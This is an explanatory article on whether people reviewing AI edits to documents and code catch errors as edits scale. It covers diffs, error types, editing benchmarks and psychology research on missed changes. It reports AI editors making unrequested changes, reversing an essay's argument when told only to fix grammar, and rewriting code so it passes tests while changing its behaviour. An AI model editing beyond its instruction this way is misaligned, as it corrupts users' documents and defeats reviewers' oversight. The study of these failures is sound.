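# Human Review of AI-Edited Documents: How Many Errors People Catch, and Whether Checking Every Change Scales

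## What reviewing an AI edit involves and how its success is measured

In human review of an AI edit, a person checks the changes an AI model has made to a document and accepts or rejects them before anyone relies on the result. The document can be a contract, a leaflet for patients, a scientific paper or a computer program. Software makers depend heavily on this step. In its guide to Claude for Word, an add-in that brings its Claude model into Microsoft Word, the AI company Anthropic tells users to review every edit before accepting it and advises against sending clients a final document that no person has reviewed.

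The guide sets no limit on how many edits a person can review this way. Six tracked changes in a contract are easy enough to read, but six hundred are much harder, especially if another batch arrives the next day. Finding out whether reading every change stays reliable as the number of changes grows requires measuring the share of wrong changes that readers catch, which is harder than it looks.

### Rewriting the text or replacing a piece of it

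An AI model can edit a document in two ways. It can write out the whole document again with the changes included, or it can issue a command for ordinary software to replace one passage.

A chatbot that receives a draft and a request for improvements typically returns a complete new draft, which the author then has to compare with the original. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 64 professionals about their editing habits. Most said they worked the suggestions back into their own draft by hand, but 17% said they copied the new version whole. Some products can make targeted edits as well as full rewrites. According to *Introducing canvas*, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to make a targeted edit when the user had selected a passage, and otherwise to favour a rewrite.

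Local replacement is more mechanical. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* describes a scheme in which the model supplies the old text and its replacement. A program then searches the file for the old text and replaces it if it finds exactly one match, identical down to the spaces. If the old text appears more than once or not at all, the program returns an error and leaves the file unchanged.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, fit both methods into one definition. An edit format is a pair of functions. Diff turns the old text C and the new text C′ into a description of the change, and Patch applies that description to the old text, so that

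Patch(C, Diff(C, C′)) = C′.

For a local replacement, the description covers only the changed passage, and Patch copies the rest of C unchanged. For a full rewrite, the description is C′ itself, so the model must retype every sentence it keeps and could alter any of them by mistake. Suppose a model miscopies one sentence in a thousand. Each rewrite of a 500-sentence report then introduces an average of 0.5 unrequested changes, which could be anywhere in the report. Replacing two sentences puts only those two at risk, because Patch copies the other 498.

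Local replacement can also fail, mostly because edits are applied in the wrong place or not applied at all. When Cheng and colleagues trained a small coding model to locate its edits by line number, it solved between 14% and 38% of the test tasks, depending on the format, compared with 57% when it rewrote the code in full. Locating edits by several lines of surrounding text raised this to 54%. Models with editing tools also do not always use them for small edits. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave four models tools for running code and writing files, and the models still tended to write out the files in full.

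### What a diff shows and what it cannot show

A diff shows the additions, deletions and replacements between two versions of a document. Most office workers know it as tracked changes. Word marks deletions with a strikethrough and additions with an underline, according to Microsoft's *Track changes in Word*.

The usual way of computing a diff goes back to work at Bell Laboratories. *An Algorithm for Differential File Comparison* (Hunt and McIlroy, 1976) describes how to find the fewest line changes that turn one file into another. This amounts to finding the longest common subsequence, the longest series of lines that occurs in both files in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lines in the series count as unchanged. Any other line is a deletion if it comes from the old file and an addition if it comes from the new one.

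The method works just as well on words. Take a two-sentence leaflet before and after an edit:

> Old: Patients should not take the tablets with milk. The usual dose is 15 mg each day.
>
> New: Patients should take the pills with milk. The normal dose is 50 mg per day.

Let P(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i old words and the first j new words. Hunt and McIlroy give a rule that builds each value from smaller ones:

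- P(i, 0) = 0 and P(0, j) = 0.
- If old word i equals new word j, then P(i, j) = 1 + P(i−1, j−1).
- If they differ, P(i, j) is the larger of P(i−1, j) and P(i, j−1).

For the opening words of the leaflet, the rule gives this table, with old words down the side and new words across the top:

| | (none) | Patients | should | take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patients | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
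| should | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| not | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| take | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The 3 in the bottom right corner means that the two openings share three words in order. Tracing a path back from that corner identifies them. "Take" matches "take", so the path moves diagonally to the 2 in the row for "not". "Not" differs from "should", and the cell above also holds a 2, so "not" is left out of the match and marked as a deletion. "Should" and "Patients" then match. Myers (1986) later found a faster method for versions that differ little, but the goal is still the smallest set of edits.

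Over the whole leaflet, 11 words match, out of 16 old ones and 15 new ones. With deletions struck through and additions in bold, the reviewer sees:

> Patients should ~~not~~ take the ~~tablets~~ **pills** with milk. The ~~usual~~ **normal** dose is ~~15~~ **50** mg ~~each~~ **per** day.

Three of the five changes are harmless. Of the other two, one raises the dose more than threefold and the other reverses the advice about milk. All five look alike, and the reversal is the smallest mark, a single struck-out word with no replacement. A line-by-line diff would be even less helpful, because it would mark both sentences as replaced and leave the reader to find the five differences.

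The algorithm tests only whether two words are identical, so it can't show whether a change is right. If a doctor had asked for a dose of 50 mg, the same mark would record a correct edit. Laban, Schnabel and Neville ran into this problem when they scored edited recipes. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg keeps the amount the same, but changing it to 800 g ruins the dish. To tell such cases apart, they had to write a separate parser for each of 52 kinds of document.

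A diff also doesn't mark text that should have changed but didn't. Suppose the doctor wanted 50 mg throughout, but a dosing table on page nine still gives 15. That row is the same in both versions, so the diff doesn't mark it. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) scores coverage, the share of the required edits that the model made, separately from preservation, the share of the other text that it kept. In a small test on 64 passages of prose, one search-and-replace editor preserved 97.5% of the text but made only 6.8% of the required edits. Most of its commands had failed to apply, so its diffs would have been short and easy to approve.

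### Kinds of editing error

A requested change is wrong when the model carries out the instruction badly or only in part. *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of doctors revising AI-written answers to patients, found five cases where the model did not follow an editing instruction exactly as the doctor meant it. Highlighted changes helped the doctors catch such errors quickly. It also helped that they knew what they had asked for and roughly where to look.

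An unrequested change gives the reviewer no such clue. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes a scientific manuscript with one faulty citation in its results. A rewrite fixes the citation but also changes "12 layers" to "16 layers" in a different section, and the document still compiles. Yang scripted this rewrite to test a safeguard, so the example doesn't show how often models make such errors.

Unrequested changes make an edit harder to review even when they do no damage. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives an example of a bug that could be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, all of which a reviewer would have to read. Both versions passed the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues also had three developers compare pairs of working repairs. When the developers had a preference, they found the repair with less excess editing easier to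 review about 95% of the time. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found a similar pattern in essay revision, where models replace far more of the original wording than human revisers do.

An omission is content that an edit wrongly removed. A diff shows it as struck text, but someone who reads only the clean new version sees no sign of it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville found that weaker models did most of their damage by deleting content, while the strongest models did most of theirs by corrupting content that stayed in place. If that pattern holds, better models will leave fewer gaps, and a larger share of their errors will be plausible but wrong text, which is probably harder to spot.

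The last kind is a shift of meaning. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) starts with the example of a mineral sample containing "roughly" 1.5 percent water, which an editor changes to "exactly" 1.5 percent. A true value of 1.49 percent fits the original sentence but contradicts the edited one. Kaliutau's test is to look for a situation that the source allows and the rewrite rules out, which a reviewer can do without knowing about minerals. For example, changing "often" to "always" rules out the exceptions that the source allowed.

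These kinds of error overlap. Deleting the "not" from the leaflet is an unrequested change, an omission and a shift of meaning, so anyone counting errors has to decide beforehand how to count such cases.

### Counting what a reviewer catches

Suppose a reader goes through 200 changes, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Reader rejects | Reader approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
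| Correct changes | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 21 | 179 | 200 |

Suppose a reader reviews 200 changes, 20 of which contain errors, and rejects 12 of those 20 along with 9 correct changes. The catch rate is the share of errors the reader finds, 12 of 20, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct changes the reader rejects, 9 of 180, or 5%. Prevalence is the share of reviewed changes that contain an error, 20 of 200, or 10%. The share of correct decisions is a misleading measure of success, because a reader who approved all 200 changes without looking would be right 90% of the time and catch no errors.

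The table, like a diff, covers only the changes that were made. Suppose there were also five places that should have changed but didn't. The diff wouldn't mark them, and if a reader working from it missed all five, the catch rate would fall from 12 of 20 errors (60%) to 12 of 25 (48%). A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which errors it counts.

Calibration is how closely people's confidence in a review matches its measured catch rate. A firm is badly calibrated if its reviewers catch 60% of errors but it treats every reviewed contract as clean. It would be relying on the same reviewers sensibly if it expected eight of every twenty errors to remain and arranged a second check of the clauses where a missed error would do harm.

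### Why researchers plant errors

In ordinary work nobody can fill in that table. The office has a record of the 12 errors that the reader caught but not of the ones the reader missed, so it can't tell whether the document held 13 errors or 130. Calculating the share caught requires knowing the total, so researchers put known errors into a text and count how many a reader finds.

AI editors can be scored the same way. Zhu and colleagues took 400 correct programs and damaged each in one or two places. They therefore knew the smallest repair and could count any change beyond it as excess. But a program can have more than one good fix. When they audited 100 of the most excessive repairs, about 18% of those they could classify were valid alternatives.

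Planting errors also lets researchers test whether the same error is harder to catch when the text around it changes. Kaliutau did this with AI models as judges, not people. Kaliutau planted one shift of meaning in each of 80 passages and asked four models whether the altered passage kept the original meaning. A second version kept the planted sentence word for word but reworded everything around it. Each judge also saw a passage it should approve and one it should reject, to expose any judge that gave every passage the same verdict. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 altered passages when the surrounding text was unchanged and 60 of 77 when it was reworded. The other three judges' rates of wrong approval also rose, each by at least 23 percentage points.

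In one case DeepSeek noticed that a reworded passage had changed "often" to "always", called the shift "minor", and approved it. A short checklist of things to verify, such as qualifications and frequencies, cut wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points, so a catch rate depends partly on the standard the reviewer is told to apply.

Planted errors also distort the measurement. The researcher chooses how many to plant and of what kind, which sets the prevalence of errors and much of the difficulty of finding them. The text may also contain errors that the researcher didn't plant. Of 24 reworded passages that Kaliutau examined, 20 showed a possible shift beyond the planted one. A reviewer who flagged such a shift would be right, but a careless scorer would record a false alarm.

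### When the changes multiply

As edits grow, more errors get through even if the catch rate stays constant. A reader who catches 60% of errors misses 8 out of 20 and 80 out of 200. The rate may also fall if readers tire or if each wrong change sits among more harmless ones, as it did for Kaliutau's judges.

When a document is edited repeatedly, a wrong figure that a reader has approved becomes part of the old text, so the next diff does not mark it. Only a comparison with a baseline, the last version known to be good, would show the figure as a change again.

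Several kinds of evidence help show whether review still works under these conditions. Benchmarks count the unrequested changes AI editors make, and laboratory psychology examines why people overlook small differences. In some experiments, researchers plant a known number of errors in AI-written drafts and count how many people find. Records and surveys cover review at work, where the total number of errors is usually unknown. Calculations apply measured catch rates to large edits and long edit histories, and tests of tools measure how much a better display or an automatic check can reduce the reader's work.

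## Benchmarks of AI editors: what they change without being asked

The number of errors a reviewer has to find depends first on how many the AI editor makes. Researchers estimate this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let them compare models on the same work.

*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one of the newest benchmarks, tested eight AI agents on 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word. Each agent combined a model with a program that lets it open and change files. Of the tasks, 546 required a single edit, such as putting one word in bold, and 96 combined several, such as inserting a chart below a heading and then labelling its data. A program opened each finished file in Word and checked whether the requested change was there and whether selected features of the rest, such as the surrounding text or the number of paragraphs, had stayed the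 same. An agent passed a task only if every check succeeded. Three people did the same tasks for comparison.

| | Single edits passed | Combined edits passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 67.6% | 61.5% |
| Kimi Code with K3 | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Mini Agent with MiniMax M3 | 47.3% | 29.2% |
| People (average of three) | 85.2% | 69.4% |

The best agent did slightly better than the people on single edits and much better on combined ones, so a reviewer can't assume that editing by hand would have been better. Even so, that agent failed one in eight single edits. The weakest agent failed more than two-thirds of the combined tasks.

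To pass, an agent must make the right edit without damaging the surrounding content, so the failure rate alone doesn't show how many unrequested changes the agents made. Some failures don't involve wording at all. If an agent types bullet characters instead of creating a list, for example, the page looks right but Word won't treat the lines as a list. Park and colleagues also built the test files to hold only what each task needed, so the agents had little else to damage.

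### A test in which nothing should change

Laban and colleagues isolated unrequested changes by giving a model two instructions that cancel each other out. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* reports the results from their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, which Microsoft Research released in April 2026.

One of its documents is a real accounting ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model is asked to split the ledger into separate files by expense category and then, in a fresh session, to merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect editor would reproduce the original ledger, so any missing or altered entry is an omission or an unrequested change, and nobody has to write a reference answer to detect it.

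This let Laban and colleagues cover 52 kinds of professional document, from Python code and crystallography files to subtitles, recipes and sheet music. They built 310 test cases, which they call work environments. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of opposite instructions, and some related files that the model doesn't need, such as Hack Club's policy on reimbursing expenses. A token is a word or part of one, and 1,000 tokens is roughly 750 English words.

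One pair of instructions makes a round trip. The main experiment chains ten round trips, with the output of one as the input of the next, so the model edits the document 20 times. The score after k edits is

RS@k = sim(s, s′),

where s is the original document, s′ is the document after k/2 round trips, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. RS@20 therefore compares the original with whatever is left after ten round trips. A model could earn a perfect score by returning the document untouched every time, so Laban and colleagues checked that the models were really attempting the edits.

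Recipes show why they didn't simply compare the two texts. A program first splits a recipe into ingredients, steps and tips, which make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Suppose a cake has eight ingredients and, to keep the sum simple, each counts equally and scores zero if its quantity is wrong. If 200 g of butter becomes 800 g and everything else survives, the recipe scores

0.4 × 7/8 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.95.

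Comparing the texts character by character would rank the errors in the wrong order. In a 1,500-character recipe, changing 200 to 800 alters one character, so the texts remain 99.9% alike. Rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg is harmless and gets a full 1 under parsed scoring, but it alters four characters.

General-purpose similarity measures, including asking GPT-5.4 to compare the documents, were poor substitutes for parsing. When Laban and colleagues tried them, none explained more than 25% of the variation in the parsed scores.

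### How much survived 20 edits

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table gives the scores of six, as percentages.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

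The top three models lost 25 points on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50. Laban and colleagues describe the first figure as 25% of document content, but it measures a fall in the similarity score, not the share of words lost. In the cake example, one wrong digit lowered the score by five points, so a score of 75 might mean that a quarter of a ledger's entries vanished or that a few important figures changed.

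Results depended heavily on the kind of document. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models finished without loss. Laban and colleagues counted a model as ready for a field if it scored at least 98% after 20 edits, a standard Gemini 3.1 Pro met in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models did better on repetitive, tightly structured documents, such as records of chess games, and worse on fiction, earnings statements and music notation. Reliable edits to code are therefore weak evidence that an AI will edit an earnings statement reliably.

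Scores were lower on longer documents, and the gap widened with each round of editing. GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% on documents of 1,000 tokens after two edits and 91.4% after 20. On documents of 10,000 tokens, around 15 pages, it scored 90.1% after two edits and 59.9% after 20. Removing the unneeded files also made more difference after more edits, raising GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two and by 6.3 points after 20. Testing the model with only a few edits to a short document would have made it look much safer than it was.

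The four models that Laban and colleagues tested with editing tools did worse than without them, losing about six more points on average after 20 edits, even though the tools should have limited the damage. The tasks may partly explain this. Splitting a ledger by category touches every entry, so a tool can leave little of the text alone. Laban and colleagues also found that models handled local changes better than this kind of reorganisation, which suggests that someone who asks for one corrected clause faces less risk than these scores imply.

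### A few bad rounds

In individual runs, a model would return the document almost intact for several round trips and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Averaged across runs, this looks like a gradual loss of a point or two at a time. Laban and colleagues call any drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure, and these failures account for about 80% of the damage they measured. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, and 38.1% had at least one by the tenth. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 13.9% and 55.2%.

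Spot checks work poorly against this pattern. If one round in ten causes most of the damage, a person who reads one round at random has a 10% chance of picking it. Stronger models had fewer critical failures, and these happened later, so a user may see several clean results before the first bad one.

A large failure can still be easy to notice. If the model drops a whole category of expenses, the treasurer will probably see the gap. One wrong amount among hundreds of correct ones might lower the score by a point or less and be much harder to find.

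Over many rounds, damage built up more slowly than simple compounding would predict. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after its first round trip. At that rate, its score after ten would have been 0.943¹⁰, or about 56%, but it scored 71.5%. This may be partly because the experiment reused instructions once a document's five to ten pairs ran out, and a repeated edit can't remove an entry that is already gone. In runs of 100 edits, GPT-5.4 still fell below 60%, with no sign of levelling off. Early scores were also a poor guide to later ones, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits but finished 16 points apart.

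Repeated editing can also push a text steadily in one direction. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), language models repeatedly paraphrased medical text, and with each round more of the results expressed greater certainty than the source. A reviewer who compares only the ninth version with the tenth might see "likely" become "very likely" and let it pass, without knowing that the first version had "may".

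Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* sets out the limits of DELEGATE-52. It describes the benchmark as a stress test of long runs of edits with little human checking in between. The researchers used a simple set of tools, which they say doesn't represent commercial systems built for a particular job. They didn't measure whether the models completed their tasks or whether users would have been satisfied. The note says commercial systems can add checks that reduce the damage, but gives no figures for the reduction.

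The lack of checking makes the scores more useful for judging human review, because they measure how much damage a reviewer would have had to catch. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7%, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5%. Because models have improved so quickly, the 25-point loss probably overstates the damage that newer models such as Opus 5 would do.

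### Essays that came back with a different argument

A more familiar request is to improve a piece of prose. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* uses 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each first draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers later gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, three small commercial models. They used five kinds of instruction, asking the models to revise generally, make only necessary corrections, fix the grammar, complete the essay or expand it.

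One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, told to fix only the grammar, changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's judgement. Haiku kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, though it no longer fits. It also removed the "perhaps" and added a condition that the country must first be able to introduce the cars efficiently.

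It is harder to say how often this happened, because the researchers relied heavily on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The researchers reduced each list to a point on a flat map and drew an arrow from the first draft to the revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' were longer and mostly pointed the same way. The models' shifts remained substantial when the instruction was to fix the grammar or make minimal edits.

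Long arrows are weak evidence of changed meaning. Embeddings depend on a text's vocabulary and style as well as its claims, so a formal rewrite of a chatty paragraph can be far from the original on the map even if it makes the same argument. A small change with serious consequences, such as a dose of 50 mg instead of 15 mg, may barely move the point. Laban and colleagues decided against embeddings for DELEGATE-52 because they miss such fine differences. The maps do show that the models rewrote the essays much more heavily than the students did and pushed them towards a common style.

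The experts' comments are another complication. They dealt with claims and evidence as well as wording, and a model told to fix only the grammar might have been trying to act on them, because it received them too. But the comments seem to have restrained the models overall, and changes in emotional language were larger when the researchers left the comments out.

Simple word counts are firmer evidence. Even when told to make only necessary corrections, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. When students revised their own essays, the share of each type of word typically changed by less than 5%. In a diff, the models' substitutions would appear as a long series of marks, most of them matters of taste, and a reversed conclusion would look like any other mark. Kaliutau found that AI judges were much worse at spotting a change of meaning in that situation.

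### Code that works but has changed too much

An essay has no single correct revision, so it is hard to say how much of an edit was excessive. This is easier with code. Zhu and colleagues damaged their test programs themselves, so they knew the smallest repair and could measure how far an edit went beyond it.

Their measure counts tokens, which here are the names and symbols that make up the code. The distance d(X, Y) is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn program X into program Y, divided by the length of the longer program. If C is the damaged program, G the smallest repair and M the model's repair, then

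excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C).

If a damaged function has 100 tokens and one is wrong, the smallest repair replaces that token, so d(G, C) is 1/100, or 0.01. If the model replaces it and also adds 25 tokens of extra checks, it has made 26 changes and produced a program of 125 tokens, so d(M, C) is 26/125, or 0.208, and the excess is about 0.2. The average excess for leading models was 0.195.

Models that were good at fixing bugs differed widely in how much else they changed. GPT-5.5, on its high reasoning setting, repaired 82% of the programs, but its excess of 0.299 was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7, another strong model. Zhu and colleagues also gave 20 models five attempts each at the one-line bug that GPT-5.4 had fixed with 60 new lines. Among the models that succeeded every time, each model's typical repair inserted between 2 and 60 lines, so the reviewer's workload would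 have depended heavily on the choice of model.

When Zhu and colleagues asked models to "keep as much of the original code as possible", average excess editing fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and GPT-5.5's nearly halved, to 0.159. The share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. Extra reasoning was less dependable, reducing excess editing in some models and increasing it in others.

Training may explain part of this unnecessary editing, since rewarding a model only for passing tests does nothing to discourage it. A small model that Zhu and colleagues trained this way had an average excess of 0.189. When they also penalised unnecessary changes, the excess fell to 0.050 and the model repaired slightly more programs.

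Even with the request for restraint, two-thirds of the excess remained, and some of it could do harm. Zhu and colleagues used AI models to label the kinds of change in 530 heavily over-edited repairs. About 64% added general-purpose checks or fallbacks, which are mostly a nuisance to read. But about 35% changed what the function returned or how it affected other data, and every one of these repairs had passed its tests. The functions averaged about ten lines. In a large program, other code may depend on what a function returns or how it affects other data, so a change like this could cause a fault far from the line the user wanted fixed.

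### Changes that should have followed

A model told to preserve text may leave alone something that ought to change. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tested this with artificial research papers in which one altered fact makes other sentences out of date. In one paper, a collection of 215 documents shrinks to 80. The models updated nearly every sentence that repeated the number. They had more trouble with sentences that depended on it indirectly, such as a description of the collection as "neither tiny nor sprawling". The best of five AI editing systems corrected about 70% of these sentences and the worst about 15%. Asking the best model to write a plan first lowered its rate to 55%.

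The problem also occurs in real papers. Kruthof used an AI classifier to search 199 recent papers on language benchmarks and datasets. In 74 of them, the classifier found descriptions that depended on a particular figure.

Models also have trouble keeping cross-references consistent. Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, gave six somewhat older models a whole document and had them edit one section. The models averaged 57% on a measure of whether the document's structure and cross-references stayed consistent. Giving the models a map of which passages depended on which, and checking the result against it, raised the average to 76%.

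### What the reviewer has to read

The tasks in these benchmarks differ too much to give a single error rate for everyday editing, but DELEGATE-52 gives a rough idea of how rare serious failures can be. In the first round trip, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in about one run in 15, so a reviewer would see around 14 documents without a critical failure for each document with one.

The reviewer would still have to read the other changes in all 15. If a grammar edit makes 60 changes to an essay and one of them reverses the conclusion, fewer than 2% of the changes are harmful. The reader can't tell from the 59 harmless changes that the other one is harmful, and people tend to miss problems they rarely encounter.

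## Laboratory studies: why readers miss small changes

A person looking for one harmful edit among 60 is much like an airport screener looking for a weapon, since nearly everything either of them examines is harmless. Psychologists have studied this kind of search for decades, along with several other reasons people overlook things in plain view. Most of their experiments used pictures, clock faces or computer code, and the volunteers often had little at stake and no chance to look again. Some of the results apply to reading a diff better than others.

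### Errors that seldom occur

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool, such as a hammer, among overlapping pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one display in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

The usual explanation is that people change how much evidence they want before they report a problem. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, keeps this separate from how well they can tell good items from bad ones. Applied to a diff, it assumes that each change gives the reader some impression of wrongness, x. For correct changes x varies around 0, and for wrong changes it varies around a higher value, d′, in both cases along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reader rejects a change if x is above a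 threshold c. If p is the prevalence of errors, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of a false alarm, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)F / (pM)].

Take a reader with a d′ of 2 who treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly. If half the changes are wrong, the best threshold is 1, and the reader catches 84% of the errors. If one in ten is wrong, the best threshold rises to 2.1. For 1,000 changes with 100 errors, the two thresholds give these results:

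| | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 84 | 46 |
| Errors missed | 16 | 54 |
| Correct changes rejected | 143 | 16 |
| Total mistakes | 159 | 70 |

With the higher threshold, the reader makes fewer than half as many mistakes but misses more than three times as many errors. The reader's eyesight and effort are the same in both columns. Whether the higher threshold makes sense depends on how bad missing an error is compared with rejecting a correct change. If missing an error is nine times as bad, the fraction in the formula becomes 0.9/0.9, its logarithm is 0, and the best threshold is 1 again. For a leaflet about drug doses, where a false alarm wastes a minute of someone's time and a miss could injure a patient, the best threshold is probably lower still.

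Wolfe and colleagues tested this account in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). As tools became rarer, misses went up and false alarms went down, which is what a higher threshold would produce. The volunteers also gave up sooner on displays where they saw no tool. Short bursts of practice with frequent tools and feedback reduced misses. Reviewers of real documents seldom get such feedback.

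Fleck and Mitroff objected in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that many of the misses might be accidental key presses, because people who have pressed "no" dozens of times in a row may press it again before they can stop themselves. When Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) repeated the test with harder displays that resembled luggage, and volunteers still missed many of the rare targets even though they could correct themselves. A person reading a diff can also go back and should be able to correct some slips of this kind, but going back doesn't help if they never suspected the change.

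*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found that radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. The study added a set of breast scans, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of a screening clinic, where few scans show cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same scans as a separate set, so the effect isn't confined to volunteers with nothing at stake. Gur and colleagues (2003) had found no significant effect of prevalence when radiologists read chest images in sets where between 2% and 28% showed a given abnormality. But they scored readers on how well they could tell normal images from abnormal ones, a measure that doesn't change if readers only shift their threshold for calling an image abnormal, so the two results are compatible.

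### Time on task

During the Second World War, radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed signals on long watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reproduced the problem with a blank clock face. A pointer moved one step each second, and 12 times in each half-hour it took a double step, which the observer had to report. Observers missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. The miss rate then levelled off, reaching 28% by the end of two hours.

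The double steps were rare, at 12 in about 1,800 movements, but they were as rare at the beginning of the watch as at the end, so rarity alone can't explain the decline. It might explain part of it, since an observer needs a while to learn how rare they are. Ordinary tiredness doesn't fit very well either, because most of the drop came early in the watch, and a telephone message urging the observer to do better restored performance for a time. A reviewer who starts work exhausted has a different problem and would probably do badly from the first page.

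Mackworth's clock is a poor model of a document in one respect, because its pointer moved on whether or not the observer was paying attention, while a reader sets the pace and can reread a paragraph. Parasuraman (1979) found that people lost their ability to tell signals from non-signals only when events came quickly and they had to compare each one with something held in memory. A diff shows the old and new wording together, so the reader has much less to remember, although checking a dose against a table 20 pages earlier still relies on memory. The greater risk for someone reading at their own pace is probably skimming.

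It is unclear whether this happens to people who review AI output month after month. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) note in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that findings from studies of AI-written code conflict on whether human checking is getting weaker or stronger.

### Wrong words that look right

Even alert readers have trouble catching a wrong word that is itself a real word. Raymond Panko, who has compiled human error rates from many fields, estimates that proofreaders catch about 90% of misspellings that don't form a word, such as "hte", but only about 70% of those that form another word, such as "there" for "their". A misspelling like "hte" looks odd in any context, while a reader has to follow the sentence to notice that "there" is wrong.

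AI models seldom misspell anything, so the lower figure is more relevant, though it is probably still too high. A reader can spot "there" in place of "their" from the grammar, but can spot "50 mg" in place of "15 mg" only by knowing the right dose or looking it up.

People also have trouble checking numbers in tables. In one of Panko's experiments, students searching a spreadsheet for planted errors found 63% when they worked alone and 83% in groups of three. If each student missed errors independently, a group of three should find about 95% (1 − 0.37³). The shortfall suggests that people tend to miss the same errors, though a group can also lose a correct finding in discussion.

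Knowing a text can help or hurt proofreading. *Proofreading Familiar Text* (Levy, 1983) found that people caught more misspellings in a passage they had read before. But *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading* (Daneman and Stainton, 1993) found that writers caught fewer errors in their own essays than in other people's. Because writers know what they meant, they can read the intended sentence instead of the one on the page.

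Both effects apply to authors who review an AI edit of their own work. They are more likely than anyone else to remember that the dose was 15 mg, but also more likely to see "15" where the page now has "50". Neither experiment tested text that somebody else had altered after the writer finished it, so it's hard to say which effect would be stronger. Marking the change should at least make it harder to see the old wording in place of the new.

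### Looking without noticing

People can miss large changes when nothing draws their eye to them, an effect psychologists call change blindness. In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) showed volunteers a photograph that alternated with an altered copy, in which an object had moved, changed colour or vanished. When the two versions followed each other directly, the volunteers spotted the difference in about a second, because the altered spot seemed to flicker. When a blank screen separated the versions for less than a tenth of a second, they took about five seconds to find a change to something central to the scene and about eleven to find one in the background.

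Tracked changes do roughly what the flicker did, drawing the eye to each edit. A reader given only the clean new version has no such cue and must compare it with their memory of the old one, which they may have read the day before.

People can look directly at something and still not notice it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) put a picture of a gorilla into a set of lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules. Twenty of them didn't report the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. The radiologists were looking for something else, and a reader checking a contract for price changes might miss a change to liability in the same way.

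Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, used AI-edited photographs to try to separate looking at a change from recognising it. The 59 participants viewed the pictures online and judged whether AI had modified each one, while their webcams recorded roughly where they were looking. The edits were either small (5% to 10% of the picture) or large (25% to 40%), and either plausible or absurd. In one bedroom scene, the small edit replaced a dog with a cat or a toaster, and the large one replaced the bed with a leather ottoman or a surfboard.

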